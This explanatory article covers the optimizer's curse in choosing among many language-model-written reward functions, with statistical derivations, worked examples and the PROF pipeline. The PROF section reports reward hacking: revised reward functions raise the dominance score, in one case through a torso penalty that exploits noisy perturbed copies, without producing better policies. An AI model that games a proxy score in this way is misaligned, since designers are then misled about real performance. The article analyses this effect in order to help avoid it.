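# The optimizer's curse when picking the best of many candidate reward functions

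## Candidate reward functions and the scores used to choose among them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number, and adjusts its behaviour to make later numbers higher. A reward function computes that number from the state of the environment, the agent's action, and often the state that follows. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps states to actions. For a simulated walking robot, the reward function might add to the reward for forward speed and subtract a little for wasted effort. In practice, it is a program of a few dozen lines.

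Writing such a program well is hard. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said that their rewards were suboptimal. The paper's system, also called EUREKA, gives a language model the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and the model writes 16 candidate reward functions at a time. A candidate is a proposed reward function that a designer could use to train a policy, and the pool is the set of N candidates from which the designer picks one.

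Sampling many candidates at once partly guards against broken code. If 70% of independent samples crash, the chance that all 16 crash is 0.7 to the power 16, about 0.3%, and Ma and colleagues found at least one working program in the first batch for every environment they tried. The larger reason is that quality varies widely. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, call automated reward design a high-variance problem in which the average candidate fails, so finding a good one takes many runs. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, found similar variation when they asked a language model for reward functions for an insulin-dosing task. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means full agreement with the intended ranking of outcomes, the mean over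 three runs was 0.27 with a standard error of 0.29, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 between runs.

The pool of candidate reward functions can be large. EUREKA's standard search uses five restarts of five rounds each, with 16 candidates per round, for a total of 400 per environment. *MLREF* (2026), a later system, runs its pipeline three times, each with nine rounds of three variants, for a total of 81 candidates, and keeps the result of the best run.

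Designers want to choose a reward function from the pool before they deploy any policy, because a bad policy does harm once it is deployed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway vehicle control. *medR* (2026) concerns rewards for clinical decisions, with policies learned from stored patient records. Designers would not test 16 insulin policies on patients to find the best reward function. Testing policies on a physical robot is less objectionable, but each trial still takes time and may break something.

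The true value of a candidate is how well a policy trained on it would do at the designer's actual goal, measured on one scale for all candidates. In *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026), a training algorithm turns the reward function r into a policy, and a fitness function F assigns that policy a number. True value therefore depends on both the reward function and how the policy is trained. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward can perform very differently under the same algorithm when the settings change, so it makes sense to fix the algorithm and its settings, and to average over the random seeds that start each training run.

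An offline score is an estimate of a candidate's value made without deploying the policy that the candidate would train. It may come from stored data, a simulator or a judge. Some offline scores require a full training run in simulation, and others need no training.

### Why a candidate's own return cannot rank it

The return of a trajectory (a step-by-step record of one episode) is the sum of the rewards along it. Each candidate reward function has its own units, so we cannot choose the best candidate by comparing the returns that each assigns to its own policy.

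The return that each candidate reward function gives under its own formula is a poor score for choosing among candidates, because it depends on the formula's scale. For example, the PROF system produced two reward functions for the same simulated walker. The early version gives 10 points per step for each metre per second of forward speed, and the revised version gives 5. A robot that walks at 2 metres per second for 1,000 steps therefore gets 20,000 points from this term under the early version and 10,000 under the revised one. Multiplying a whole reward function by ten multiplies every return by ten but leaves the best policy unchanged. A more basic problem is that a function that rewarded standing still would give an excellent return to a robot that stood still, even though the robot is meant to walk.

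Normalising each candidate's returns does not make the candidates comparable. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) standardise the returns, then choose the reward function that most clearly separates the estimated returns of a known good policy from those of a known bad one. In their test on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the gaps between the two policies' mean returns are on the order of 10⁻¹⁶, the size of rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. This is expected, because standardising a set of returns sets its mean to zero. Their other two measures compare the shapes of the distributions and favour different candidates. The Jensen-Shannon divergence favours the baseline reward function, which Singh and colleagues report as the best, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence favours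 a variant with fewer components.

A usable score must be based on a standard independent of the candidate reward functions, such as a measure of success at the task or an ordering of behaviours that someone trusts.

### The main kinds of offline score

To compute an agreement score, the designer collects pairs of trajectories with a judgement of which is better in each pair, then checks how often a candidate's returns put the pairs in the same order. Only the order counts, so the candidate's units don't affect the score. One such score is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) restates. Without ties, it is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the total. A candidate that agrees with 85 of 100 judgements scores 0.70.

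The noise in that figure comes from the choice of pairs and from the people or programs that label them. If the 100 pairs are independent, the standard error of the 0.70 is about 0.07, easily enough to reorder two close candidates. An agreement score also weights all parts of the ordering, whereas a trained policy ends up in the part that the candidate ranks highest, so two candidates with equal coefficients can differ in the region that matters for the policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard the wide coverage as an advantage, given a large and varied set of trajectories. They also have a fair reason to avoid training policies, which takes a lot of computation in their environments.

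Training a policy in a simulator gives a closer estimate of a reward function's true value. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), a language model proposes K candidates per generation, a filter removes invalid ones, and the system trains on each survivor and selects by estimated success at the original task. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the search as a tree but also trains a policy for every reward function in it. These scores are noisy because the trained policy depends on the random seed and its measured success depends on the test episodes. For their final results, Ma and colleagues average five training runs per reward function. Training budgets add a different kind of error. *MLREF* trains for 3,000 epochs during its search and 20,000 in the final evaluation, so its search may favour rewards that speed up early learning over those that produce better policies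 after full training.

A designer without a simulator may have logs of another policy's behaviour, and off-policy evaluation uses such logs to estimate what a new policy would have achieved. Importance sampling reweights the logged actions by how likely the new policy was to take them (a later section explains the weights), but its estimates vary widely when the two policies differ. Other estimators fit a model to the logs, which makes the estimates vary less but biases them wherever the model is wrong. In the Lunar Lander test of Singh and colleagues, a fitted model estimated a return of about 9,247 for a policy whose true return was about 119. The model still ranked the three policies trained on logged data correctly, so estimates that are useless for forecasting returns can still help a designer choose among policies.

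Language models can also act as judges. Cardenoso and Caarls's system, LEARN-Opt, trains a policy on each candidate and records its raw behaviour. Language models then generate the performance metrics and the ranking criterion from a written description of the task, with no human definition of success. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead use a language model to label which of two imagined trajectories better fits a written specification. These judges are noisy because their outputs are samples, so a second run may produce different metrics or labels. When the labels come from a language model, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume they are noiseless when fitting the reward function. A designer who wanted to rely on that assumption would do well to repeat some of the queries and count how often the label changes.

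### PROF, from generation to choice

*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete pipeline that generates, scores and chooses reward functions without a simulator or any training in the loop. The setting is offline imitation learning, where the designer has a large set of recorded trajectories of unknown quality, without rewards, and a few recordings of expert behaviour. All the experiments use a single expert recording.

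PROF first prompts a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, to write five reward functions. It then scores each one on the assumption that a good reward function should give the expert trajectory at least as high a return as any trajectory in the dataset, and a higher return than a copy of the expert trajectory with random noise added.

To apply these premises, PROF first computes a return threshold λ for each candidate. Let R be the return that the candidate assigns to the expert trajectory (with several experts, the lowest of their returns). Then

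λ = (1 + δ) × R if R is zero or positive, and λ = (1 − δ) × R if R is negative,

with δ = 0.01. In both cases λ lies slightly above R unless R is zero. The margin allows for other expert-quality trajectories in the dataset, which may beat the demonstration by a little.

PROF next makes 10,000 perturbed copies of the expert trajectory by adding Gaussian noise to its observations and actions. The noise has a standard deviation equal to 5% of the variation in those quantities along the trajectory. PROF leaves the last step unchanged because noise there could turn a success into a failure. It makes the copies once and reuses them for every candidate.

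The dominance score S combines the two comparisons:

S = ½ × (share of dataset trajectories with return ≤ λ) + ½ × (share of perturbed copies with return < λ).

If a candidate gives the expert 200 points, the threshold λ is 202. If 94% of the dataset trajectories have returns of 202 or less, and 88% of the perturbed copies have returns below 202, then S is 0.91. Multiplying the candidate by ten also multiplies the threshold and all the returns by ten, so S is still 0.91 and does not depend on the candidate's units.

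After scoring, PROF shows the language model the candidates with the highest and lowest dominance scores, asks it to explain the difference, and has it write five revised versions of the highest-scoring one. PROF adds these to a buffer that keeps all the earlier candidates. The cycle repeats for a set number of rounds, and PROF returns the function with the highest dominance score in the buffer. That function is used to label the dataset with rewards, and an ordinary offline algorithm trains a policy on the labeled data. Scoring takes only a few minutes per task.

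Sun and colleagues tested the policies on 23 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behaviour from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert one. They repeated the test with different numbers of revision rounds and totalled the scores each time.

| | No revision | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in the buffer | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
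| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 686.4 | 724.8 | 719.1 | 700.0 |
| Maze navigation (6) | 397.8 | 405.8 | 409.4 | 404.4 |
| Hand manipulation (8) | 129.2 | 124.4 | 150.1 | 130.6 |
| All 23 | 1213.4 | 1255.0 | 1278.6 | 1235.0 |

Training on the benchmark's own rewards gave a total of 1186.8, so the method does well at every setting. But performance rises and then falls. The chosen function's dominance score cannot fall, because the buffer only grows and PROF always picks the highest-scoring function in it. By the third round, the winning function scored at least as high as earlier winners but produced worse policies.

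Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, meaning that further revision raises the dominance score without improving the reward function. They support this by reading the code. For one walker dataset, the function chosen after three rounds penalises changes in the height and angle of the torso, which have little to do with walking forward. Such a penalty may raise the score because independent noise at every step makes the perturbed copies jitter, so any penalty on step-to-step change lowers their returns relative to the expert's, whatever the task. The same would happen with a fresh set of perturbed copies.

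Chance is a second possible explanation, and the experiment does not distinguish it from the first. A score based on one expert trajectory contains chance error, and the highest of 20 such scores is more likely to be highest by chance than the highest of five. The 10,000 copies do little to reduce this error. They cut the sampling error of their own share to half a percentage point or less, but they all come from the same demonstration, and a different demonstration could rank the candidates differently. Rescoring the stored candidates with another expert trajectory and new perturbations could help tell the two explanations apart. If a candidate's lead disappeared, it would have been due to chance, but if the lead persisted and the policies were still poor, that would suggest a fault in the scoring rule.

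The decline is also less certain than it looks in the table. The total drops by 43.6 points from two rounds to three, but the variation between training seeds that Sun and colleagues report implies a standard error of about 19 points for that drop, if the seeds are independent. This leaves out the variation between runs of the whole pipeline, which they ran only once. On the walker dataset with the suspicious torso penalty, performance fell only from 78.1 to 77.8 in the third round, so the clearest example of a hacked score contributes almost nothing to the decline. The main comparison with other methods uses one round for locomotion and two rounds elsewhere, which are the settings with the best total of the four in each group of tasks, so the headline figures are also maxima of noisy numbers.

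### Three parts of a score

The two explanations for PROF's decline correspond to two kinds of error, and it helps to write them separately. For any candidate,

score = true value + systematic error + noise.

Noise is the part of the error that would change if the designer repeated the scoring on fresh data or seeds. It averages to zero over many repetitions and has standard deviation σ. In PROF, the error due to which expert trajectory the designer happened to record is noise. Systematic error is the part that stays the same however much data of the same kind the designer collects. Examples are the advantage that a jitter penalty gains from the perturbed copies and the gap between a simulator and the world. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a wrong model inflates the winner's estimate even though choosing and estimating use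 separate data. A later section covers systematic error.

The candidates' true values also differ, and their standard deviation across the pool is the true spread, τ. The quality of the choice depends on how σ compares with τ. The top scorer is probably a good candidate if the candidates differ greatly and the scores are precise, but the ranking is mostly noise if the candidates are nearly equal and the scores are rough.

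The equation assumes that the score and the true value are on the same scale. A simulator's success rate may already be on the right scale, but a dominance score of 0.91 can be used as a forecast only after someone works out what performance usually goes with it. Mistakes in that conversion count as systematic error. Systematic error makes the forecast less accurate, but it can change which candidate is chosen only if it differs between candidates. Much of the excess in the Lunar Lander estimates is equal for all candidates, so it doesn't affect the choice.

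The overstatement is the chosen candidate's score minus its true value. The optimizer's curse is that this overstatement is positive on average, even when every candidate's score is unbiased. It arises because a candidate is more likely to score highest when the noise in its score is positive. The next section proves this and calculates the size of the effect.

The optimizer's curse is much older than automated reward design. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits the name to Smith and Winkler in 2006 and relates the effect to overfitting in machine learning. Work on randomised experiments uses the term "winner's curse". One definition in *Valuing Winners* (2026) is the gap between the selected treatment's estimate and its true mean, which is the same overstatement.

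## Why the highest score overstates the chosen candidate, and by how much

An unbiased score is right on average for any candidate the designer names in advance, but this guarantee does not extend to the winner, because the scores determine which candidate wins. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proves the curse for unbiased estimates with a short argument that assumes nothing about the shape of the noise.

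### The proof for unbiased scores

Take a pool whose true values are fixed, and let every score be unbiased. Call the candidate with the highest score W and the candidate with the highest true value B. They may be the same candidate. The designer doesn't know which one is B, but B stays the same however the noise falls, whereas W can change each time the designer repeats the scoring. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, writes the argument as one line with two inequalities:

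score of W − true value of W ≥ score of W − true value of B ≥ score of B − true value of B.

The left inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true value than B, and the right one holds because no candidate has a higher score than W. Since B's score is unbiased, the last expression averages zero over many repetitions. The first expression is the overstatement, and it is never smaller than the last, so its average cannot be below zero.

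The average overstatement is above zero whenever another candidate could outscore B. If B always came first, the overstatement would average zero, because the winner would be fixed in advance. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) extends the result to estimates with a systematic bias. Even after an adjustment makes every estimate unbiased, the selected option's estimate is still too high on average.

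The result holds even if the errors are correlated or some candidates have noisier scores than others. But it is only about averages, and a particular winner's score may be too low. The proof also doesn't give the size of the overstatement, which depends on how far apart the candidates are.

### Three options, equal and unequal

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise on average. The forecast is wrong, but the choice does no harm here because all three options are equally good.

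They then give the options true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, with the same noise, so neighbouring options are Δ standard deviations of the noise apart. The overstatement shrinks as Δ grows, because the best option is chosen more often and its own estimate is unbiased.

The figures printed in 2006 for this case were wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed the error, and Smith and Winkler replaced the whole column in their 2007 correction to the paper. The wrong figures still circulate, for instance in Ben-Haim's notes, which reproduce the original pages.

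| Separation Δ | Overstatement as printed in 2006 | Corrected overstatement | Chance that the best option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

If a designer's candidates differ by one standard deviation of the noise, the overstatement is nearly small enough to ignore according to the printed figures, but the corrected figures show that it is still more than half a standard deviation.

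Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation model. The printed column seems to compare the top estimate with the true value of the best option, when it should have used the true value of the option chosen. At Δ = 2, the best option is passed over about 8% of the time, almost always for the middle option, whose true value is lower by 2. These wrong choices therefore lower the average true value of the chosen option by about 0.16, which is the difference between the printed 0.05 and the corrected 0.21. The same arithmetic works in the other rows.

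### The normal model

The designer doesn't know the true value of any candidate reward function. A convenient model for calculating the expected overstatement treats these values as draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ (the true spread). Each score is the candidate's true value plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ.

1. The scores are normal with standard deviation √(τ² + σ²), because the variances of independent quantities add. The expected top score is therefore m + √(τ² + σ²) × κ(N), where κ(N) is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws.

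2. A candidate's lead over the pool mean is partly real and partly noise. For normal variables, the expected noise in a lead is proportional to the noise's share of the variance. A candidate with score s has expected noise of σ²/(τ² + σ²) × (s − m).

3. This also applies to the winner. The designer chooses by looking only at the scores, and once a candidate's own score is known, the other candidates' scores carry no further information about its noise. Putting the winner's expected lead from step 1 into the expression from step 2 gives

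expected overstatement = σ²/√(τ² + σ²) × κ(N).

If all the candidates are equally good, τ is zero and the formula reduces to σ × κ(N). With three candidates, this gives 0.85σ, which matches Smith and Winkler's result. If the scores have no error, σ is zero and so is the overstatement. The factor κ(N) grows slowly with the size of the pool, as the next section describes.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives this result from a more general formula that allows for errors shared between candidates. It also notes that the real part of the winner's lead follows the breeder's equation. If a breeder selects animals for a trait, the offspring keep only the heritable fraction of their parents' advantage. Similarly, the winning candidate keeps on average only the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its measured lead.

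### Sixteen candidates and 100 preference pairs

Suppose a designer has 16 candidate reward functions, the size of one EUREKA batch, and computes an agreement score for each from 100 preference pairs, meaning judged pairs of trajectories. The score here is accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order. (Without ties, an accuracy of 0.60 is a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 0.20.)

For now, we assume a candidate's true value is the accuracy it would reach on an unlimited supply of such pairs. This sets systematic error to zero and ignores the possibility that a reward function orders trajectories well but trains a bad policy. A later section drops the assumption.

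Suppose the candidates' true accuracies have mean 0.60 and standard deviation τ = 0.05. On 100 pairs, the measured accuracy of a candidate with a true accuracy of 0.60 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, so we set the standard deviation of the noise to σ = 0.05. For now, we assume each candidate is scored on its own 100 pairs, which makes the noise independent across candidates.

The standard deviation of the scores is √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071, and κ(16) is 1.77, so the expected top score is 0.60 + 0.125 = 0.725. Since τ and σ are equal, half of the 0.125 is noise, and the chosen candidate's expected true value is 0.662. The best candidate in the pool has an expected true value of 0.60 + 0.05 × 1.77 = 0.688.

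The designer is harmed in two ways. First, the designer overestimates the winner, which scores 0.725 but has a true value of 0.662 on average, an overstatement of 0.062 when calculated before rounding. Second, the winner is worse on average than the best available candidate, by 0.688 − 0.662 = 0.026. *Valuing Winners* calls this second loss regret and gives an identity in which the overstatement equals the top score's excess over the best available true value, plus the regret. Here that is 0.037 + 0.026, which matches the 0.062 apart from rounding. The column that Smith and Winkler had to correct appears to have left out the regret.

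The highest score overstates the winner's true value in most individual choices, as well as on average. In this example, the winner's error is proportional to M + Z, where M is the highest of 16 standard normal draws and Z is one more independent draw. The sum is positive with probability 16/17, so about 94% of winners score above their true value.

The number of pairs changes both harms, but not at the same rate:

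| Pairs per candidate | σ | Expected top score | Winner's true value | Overstatement | Loss from a worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.797 | 0.639 | 0.158 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.725 | 0.662 | 0.062 | 0.026 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.699 | 0.679 | 0.020 | 0.009 |

Scoring the candidates on the least data gives the highest top score and the worst winner. A designer who compared two scoring procedures by their top scores would therefore prefer the noisier one.

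The overstatement and the loss from a worse choice also depend differently on the true spread, τ. If all 16 candidates were equally good, the overstatement would rise to 0.088 and the loss would be zero. If the candidates differed enormously, both would be close to zero. The loss is largest when τ is about 0.8σ, and the running example is close to that.

The top scorer is still the best choice that the scores allow when all of them are equally noisy, as they are here. It averages 0.662, against 0.60 for a candidate picked at random. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, writes that the "curse" lies in the over-optimistic estimate and that the optimizer's decisions need not be bad. The designer can correct the average overstatement with the Bayesian adjustment in a later section, but would need better data to avoid the loss of 0.026.

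Overestimating the winner's accuracy does harm when the designer uses its score for another decision. Suppose the designer already has a hand-written reward function with an accuracy of 0.69, measured on thousands of pairs. Switching to the winner would lower accuracy by 0.028 on average, even though its score of 0.725 makes the switch appear to be an improvement of 0.035.

A comparison of this kind is also a form of selection, and it can inflate a score even when there is only one candidate. Hu and Tang work out the case of a single proposal that is worse than the existing option by one standard deviation of the noise. Its score is unbiased overall, but when it beats the existing option, it overstates the proposal by about 1.53 standard deviations on average. With σ = 0.05, a candidate with a true accuracy of 0.60 that has to beat 0.65 would average about 0.676 when it passed.

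### Scoring all candidates on the same pairs

Most designers would collect 100 judgements and score all 16 candidates on them, rather than collect 1,600 to give each candidate its own pairs. The errors in the scores are then correlated, because if the sample happens to contain many easy pairs, all the scores rise together.

An error that all the candidates share cannot affect which one comes first. Smith and Winkler show the effect with two equally good options, each estimated too high or too low by the same fixed amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, so the higher estimate overstates by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are always equal, both estimates are too high or too low together, and the average overstatement is zero. Negative correlation increases the overstatement. If one estimate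 is always too high when the other is too low, the designer always picks the high one and overstates by the full fixed amount.

In the running example, suppose the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.5. Two candidates with accuracies of 0.60 would then both be right or both be wrong on 76% of pairs, compared with 52% if their errors were unrelated. Such overlap is plausible when one language model wrote all the candidates from the same task description, since many of them will contain similar terms.

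Half of the noise variance is then common to all the candidates, and only the other half affects the ranking. The formula still applies if σ² is replaced by 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00125:

expected overstatement = 0.00125/√(0.0025 + 0.00125) × 1.77 = 0.036.

The expected top score falls to 0.708, while the winner's true value rises from 0.662 to 0.672. The loss from a worse choice falls from 0.026 to 0.016. The designer therefore gets a better candidate with a sixteenth of the judgements.

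The shared error averages zero over many possible sets of pairs, but the designer has only one set, and that set's error is still in the winner's score. In the example, the winner's error has a standard deviation of about 0.047, compared with 0.040 when each candidate has its own pairs. The designer cannot detect the shared error by comparing the 16 scores, because it shifts them all by the same amount.

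Hu and Tang's measurements suggest that a correlation of 0.5 is realistic for text written by language models. They studied systems in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better than the current version. The part of the error specific to each rewrite made up roughly 44% to 60% of the total variance. But they measured each rewrite's gain over the current version, so the error in that version's score affects every gain and raises the shared part of the error. Reward functions scored directly on preference pairs might share less of their error.

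### How well the formula fits

The same experiments test the normal model. Hu and Tang scored each proposed instruction on 600 held-out questions, then repeatedly split those questions into a small selection set and a remainder, treating scores on the remainder as the true scores. They picked the proposal that scored best on the selection set and compared its lead over the other proposals on the two sets. With 16 selection questions, its lead on the remainder was between 1% and 51% of its lead on the selection set, depending on the setting.

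Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the normal model's prediction of the surviving fraction was off by 0.064 on average. The model's inputs came from the same data, so this is more a test of its form than a forecast. Replacing the normal distribution of true effects with the observed one reduced the error to 0.034. The observed distribution had a long lower tail because an occasional rewrite was catastrophic.

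A harder test used a spread of true effects estimated in a separate pilot. For 72 rewrites that the systems accepted in their first round, the average overstatement with 16 selection questions was 9.1 percentage points, against a predicted 9.0. With 64 questions the figures were 3.2 and 3.8, and with 256 they were 0.1 and 1.3. The predictions were much less accurate for individual settings. With 16 questions, one setting had an overstatement of 1.9 points against a prediction of 5.9, and another had 12.9 against 7.0, though each of these averages rests on only four to six rewrites. The formula seems accurate enough to distinguish an overstatement of 1 point from one of 10, but its second digit isn't reliable.

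The long lower tail matters for reward functions too, because pools written by language models often contain many failures. Suppose that eight of the 16 candidates are broken, with true accuracies of 0.50, and the other eight all have true accuracies of 0.70. The mean is 0.60 and the true spread is 0.10, so with independent noise of 0.05 the formula gives an overstatement of 0.039. But the broken candidates almost never get the highest score, so the winner is effectively chosen from eight equally good candidates, and its score overstates its accuracy by 0.05 × κ(8), or about 0.071. The failures inflate τ, which makes the ranking of the top candidates look more reliable than it is. A designer should remove the obviously broken candidates before calculating the spread, and use the number that remain as N.

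### Postdecision surprise and the winner's curse of auctions

The idea reached decision analysis through the study of disappointment. In a 1984 article on decision making, Harrison and March used "postdecision surprise" for the realised value of a chosen option minus its estimated value. A negative surprise is a disappointment. Apart from chance in how the option turns out, the overstatement is this difference with its sign reversed. Smith and Winkler adopted the term in their 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, which also cites a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for capital investment projects.

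The winner's curse is an older idea than the optimizer's curse and comes from auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces it to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote in 1971 about bidding for drilling rights. Several companies estimate the value of the same tract of land, which is worth about the same to all of them. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has likely overestimated the tract's value. Thaler distinguishes two versions of the curse. In one, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the milder one, the tract is merely worth less than the winner's experts estimated.

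Thaler's milder version is close to the optimizer's curse with τ = 0, because all the estimates concern a single value. But in an auction, competition among many bidders for one object selects the highest estimate, whereas a designer choosing a reward function acts alone and selects the highest estimate from many candidates.

A bidder and a designer need different remedies for overestimation. A lower bid reduces the bidder's risk of overpaying but also the chance of winning. More rivals make the decision harder, because winning then takes a higher bid but is also stronger evidence of an overestimate. Thaler describes experiments by Bazerman and Samuelson in which business students bid for jars of coins and other objects worth $8. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. A designer has no rivals and pays no price that depends on the score. Subtracting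 0.062 from all 16 scores would correct the forecast on average without changing the choice.

Current usage often ignores the distinction. Hu and Tang, for example, say "winner's curse" for a single system choosing among its own proposals.

Results can also disappoint because the estimates were too optimistic from the start. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to separate the two causes in 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure projects, where total costs exceeded the estimates by $2.77 billion. They attribute only about 24% of the overrun to systematic bias and the rest to selection. The split depends on their statistical model, because nobody observes what the rejected alternatives would have cost. Even so, they argue that measures against optimistic estimates, such as penalties for forecasters, might do relatively little to reduce overall disappointment.

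## What a larger pool does to the bias and to the choice

The overstatement formula depends on the number of candidates N only through κ(N), the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. A larger pool raises κ(N), which increases both the part of the winner's lead that comes from noise and the part that comes from real quality.

### How fast κ(N) grows

κ(N) has no upper limit, because a normal variable can take any value and more draws reach further into its tail. But the tail thins out quickly. The chance that a single draw exceeds x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), and the highest of N draws lies near the point that one draw in N exceeds. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N gives x = √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.97 to κ(N), and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73.

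For pools of the usual size, √(2 ln N) is a poor approximation. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, where the exact value is 1.03. For 16 candidates it gives 2.35 instead of 1.77, so a designer who used it would calculate an overstatement a third too large. The error comes from a factor that the argument above left out. The chance of exceeding x is closer to e^(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)), which is smaller, so the highest draw lies lower. A paper on random graphs, *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), gives the formula with its correction:

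κ(N) ≈ √(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ)/√(8 ln N), with γ ≈ 0.577.

The correction is 0.51 at 16 candidates and still 0.45 at 1,000. The corrected formula gives 1.85 and 3.27 for these pool sizes, compared with exact values of 1.77 and 3.24. According to *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls* (2019), there appears to be no known closed form for general N, and even the value for five draws, 1.16, is an awkward expression involving an arccosine. It is easier to estimate κ(N) by repeatedly drawing N normal numbers and averaging the maxima.

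### A worse estimate of a better candidate

In the running example, the designer scores each candidate on its own 100 preference pairs. The true accuracies have a mean of 0.60 and a spread of 0.05, and the noise is also 0.05. Only the pool size changes below.

| Candidates | κ(N) | Expected top score | Winner's true value | Overstatement | Best true value in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.673 | 0.636 | 0.036 | 0.651 |
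| 16 | 1.77 | 0.725 | 0.662 | 0.062 | 0.688 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.777 | 0.689 | 0.089 | 0.725 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.829 | 0.715 | 0.115 | 0.762 |

In this model, the overstatement nearly doubles as the pool grows from 16 candidates to 1,000, but the winner's true value also rises. The gap between the winner and the best candidate in the pool widens from 0.026 to 0.047. At every pool size, the winner achieves about 71% of the lead that a perfect choice would have had.

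A larger pool can therefore justify a switch that a small one does not, but the top score is a poor guide to when to switch. The hand-written reward function discussed earlier, with an accuracy of 0.69, was better than the average winner from 16 candidates. Replacing it with the winner from 100 candidates makes almost no difference to accuracy, although the scores indicate a gain of 0.087. With 1,000 candidates, the gain in accuracy is 0.025, while the scores indicate 0.139.

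Adding candidates improves the choice only if a higher score means a higher expected true value throughout the pool. The normal model guarantees this when all the scores are equally noisy and the extra candidates come from the same distribution as the first ones. If the noise is unequal, adding candidates can make the choice worse. Suppose the designer has 16 candidates scored on 100 pairs each and adds 100 more scored on 25 pairs each, which doubles their noise to 0.10. The top scorer then nearly always comes from the new group. Its expected score is about 0.88, but its expected true value is about 0.656, slightly below the 0.662 expected from choosing among the original 16.

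If the noise has heavier tails than a normal distribution, as it often does in estimates from logged data, the very highest scores may be almost entirely noise. If systematic error differs between candidates, a larger pool is also more likely to contain one that scores well because of a flaw in the scoring rule. Later sections cover both problems.

PROF's policies got worse as its buffer grew from 15 candidates to 20. Normally distributed noise of equal size can make the winner from a larger pool worse in a single run, but not on average. If the decline would recur in repeated runs, it must have another cause, such as a fault in the scoring rule or worse later revisions.

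### Diverse pools and near-duplicates

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the candidates' true values differ more. With 16 candidates and the noise fixed at 0.05, the overstatement is 0.088 with no true spread, 0.062 with a true spread τ of 0.05, and 0.039 with τ at 0.10. Raising τ from 0.05 to 0.10 also raises the winner's expected true value from 0.662 to 0.758. Only the spread among candidates that could win counts, as in the earlier example with eight broken candidates.

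Near-duplicates reduce the effective size of the pool. Suppose a language model returns 16 programs that are only four distinct reward functions, each written four times with different variable names. If the designer scores them all on the same pairs, copies of a function get identical scores, so the overstatement is 0.036 and the winner's expected true value is 0.636, as in a pool of four. A designer who put N = 16 into the formula would overestimate both.

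Scoring the copies on separate pairs is worse. Each copy can then get its own lucky score, while the pool still contains only four true values. The overstatement rises to about 0.07, more than for 16 distinct candidates, and the winner's true value is only about 0.64. A designer who recognised the copies could pool their evaluations, giving each of the four functions 400 pairs. The overstatement would fall to 0.012 and the winner's true value would rise to 0.646.

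Near-duplicates may share the same terms with slightly different weights, so that both their true values and their errors on the same data are close. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* gives a general result for such cases, sometimes called Slepian's lemma. If each pair of variables in one normal set differs by no more than the matching pair in another, the first set's expected maximum is no larger than the second's. Making candidates more alike therefore cannot raise the expected top score, and 16 similar candidates count as some smaller number of distinct ones.

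Language models tend to repeat themselves. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), a model searching for control heuristics kept returning to the field's conventional strategies, chiefly a standard way of rolling steel, and only one of the 52 runs found the best heuristic. This is a problem for a designer who judges a pool by its number of programs, because most extra samples repeat a familiar idea and the rare good one may not appear at all.

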